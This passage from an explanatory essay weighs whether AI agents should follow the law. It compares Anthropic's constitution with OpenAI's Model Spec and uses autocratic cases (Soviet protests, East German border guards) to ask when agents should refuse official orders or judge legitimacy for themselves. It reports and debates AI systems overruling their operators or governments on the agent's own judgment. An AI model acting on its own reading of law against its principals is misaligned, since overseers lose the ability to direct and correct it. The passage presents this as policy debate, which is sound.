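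OpenAI accepted the "all lawful purposes" term within hours of the breakdown, while stating its own three red lines against domestic mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and automated high-risk decisions, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon OpenAI Anthropic fallout comes down to three words*. Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) explains that a term that only repeats existing law can still give the company a remedy. OpenAI could treat a violation as a breach and end the contract, although it generally could not sue over other people's constitutional rights.

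### What developers tell their models about law

Anthropic trains its general-access Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version lists the rule of law and legitimate authority among many values for Claude to weigh, and it does not make legality the final test. It tells Claude never to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize extreme and illegitimate control over society. Claude should judge legitimacy by whether people gain power through a fair process, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold them to account, and whether they act openly. The document also says that Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on current law requiring them, since laws can fail or change for the worse.

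OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The December 2025 version ranks OpenAI's own basic rules above instructions from developers and users. It tells models not to engage in illegal activity and not to enforce law or morality on their own initiative. Other principles rule out uses such as mass surveillance and persecution, even where local law permits them.

Anthropic's document therefore gives a model more room to judge the law, while OpenAI's relies more on fixed instructions. Neither gives the model a procedure for deciding what the law is when a president and a court disagree. Anthropic's legitimacy test would help with an attempted coup, but much less with the TikTok order, which an elected president issued openly but which arguably exceeded his power.

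### Law-following AI under an autocracy

The most serious objection to law-following AI is that autocrats make laws too. If a statute bans criticism of the leader, a law-following AI would refuse to help a journalist publish such criticism and would help the police find her. O'Keefe and colleagues base their argument from legitimacy on democratically enacted law, so that argument gives an AI no reason to obey an autocrat's statute.

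An autocrat's government may be worse with AI agents that obey every order than with agents that follow the law, because many autocrats break their own laws. In December 1965, protesters in Moscow carried signs asking the Soviet state to respect its constitution, which promised freedom of assembly, and the police quickly detained them. An agent that took the promise seriously would have refused to help detain them. But the constitution granted that freedom in the interests of the working people, and officials decided what those interests were. An agent bound by the officials' interpretation would have helped with the arrests.

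Human rights law offers a standard from outside the state. East German border guards shot people who tried to escape to the West, and the state praised the guards instead of prosecuting them. After reunification, German courts convicted some of the guards and the leaders responsible. The European Court of Human Rights upheld convictions in 2001, relying on the right to life in East Germany's own law and in a treaty the country had ratified. An agent that judged legality by predicting enforcement, or the rulings of East German courts, would have considered the shootings lawful, while one that interpreted all of the state's legal commitments could have concluded that they were crimes.

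This reply has limits because not every government has ratified the main human rights treaties, many of the rights in them allow exceptions for public order or national security, and international bodies often can't enforce their rulings. Kolt and colleagues include international law among the sources that designers might choose, but acknowledge that building human rights into AI systems raises its own difficulties. A company that chose a strict reading of those rights would also overrule some governments on its own authority.

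Judicial review is a good safeguard only while judges are independent. An autocrat who can dismiss judges can obtain favourable rulings, and an AI agent that acts on its predictions of those rulings will then obey him. Designers could tell agents to stop deferring to courts that have lost their independence, but someone would have to decide when that had happened.

Limiting the proposal to AI agents that exercise government power would remove part of the problem. O'Keefe and colleagues think the case for law-following is strongest for these agents, and are unsure about requiring it elsewhere. A developer could then forbid police agents to break the law without requiring a journalist's assistant to obey the censor.
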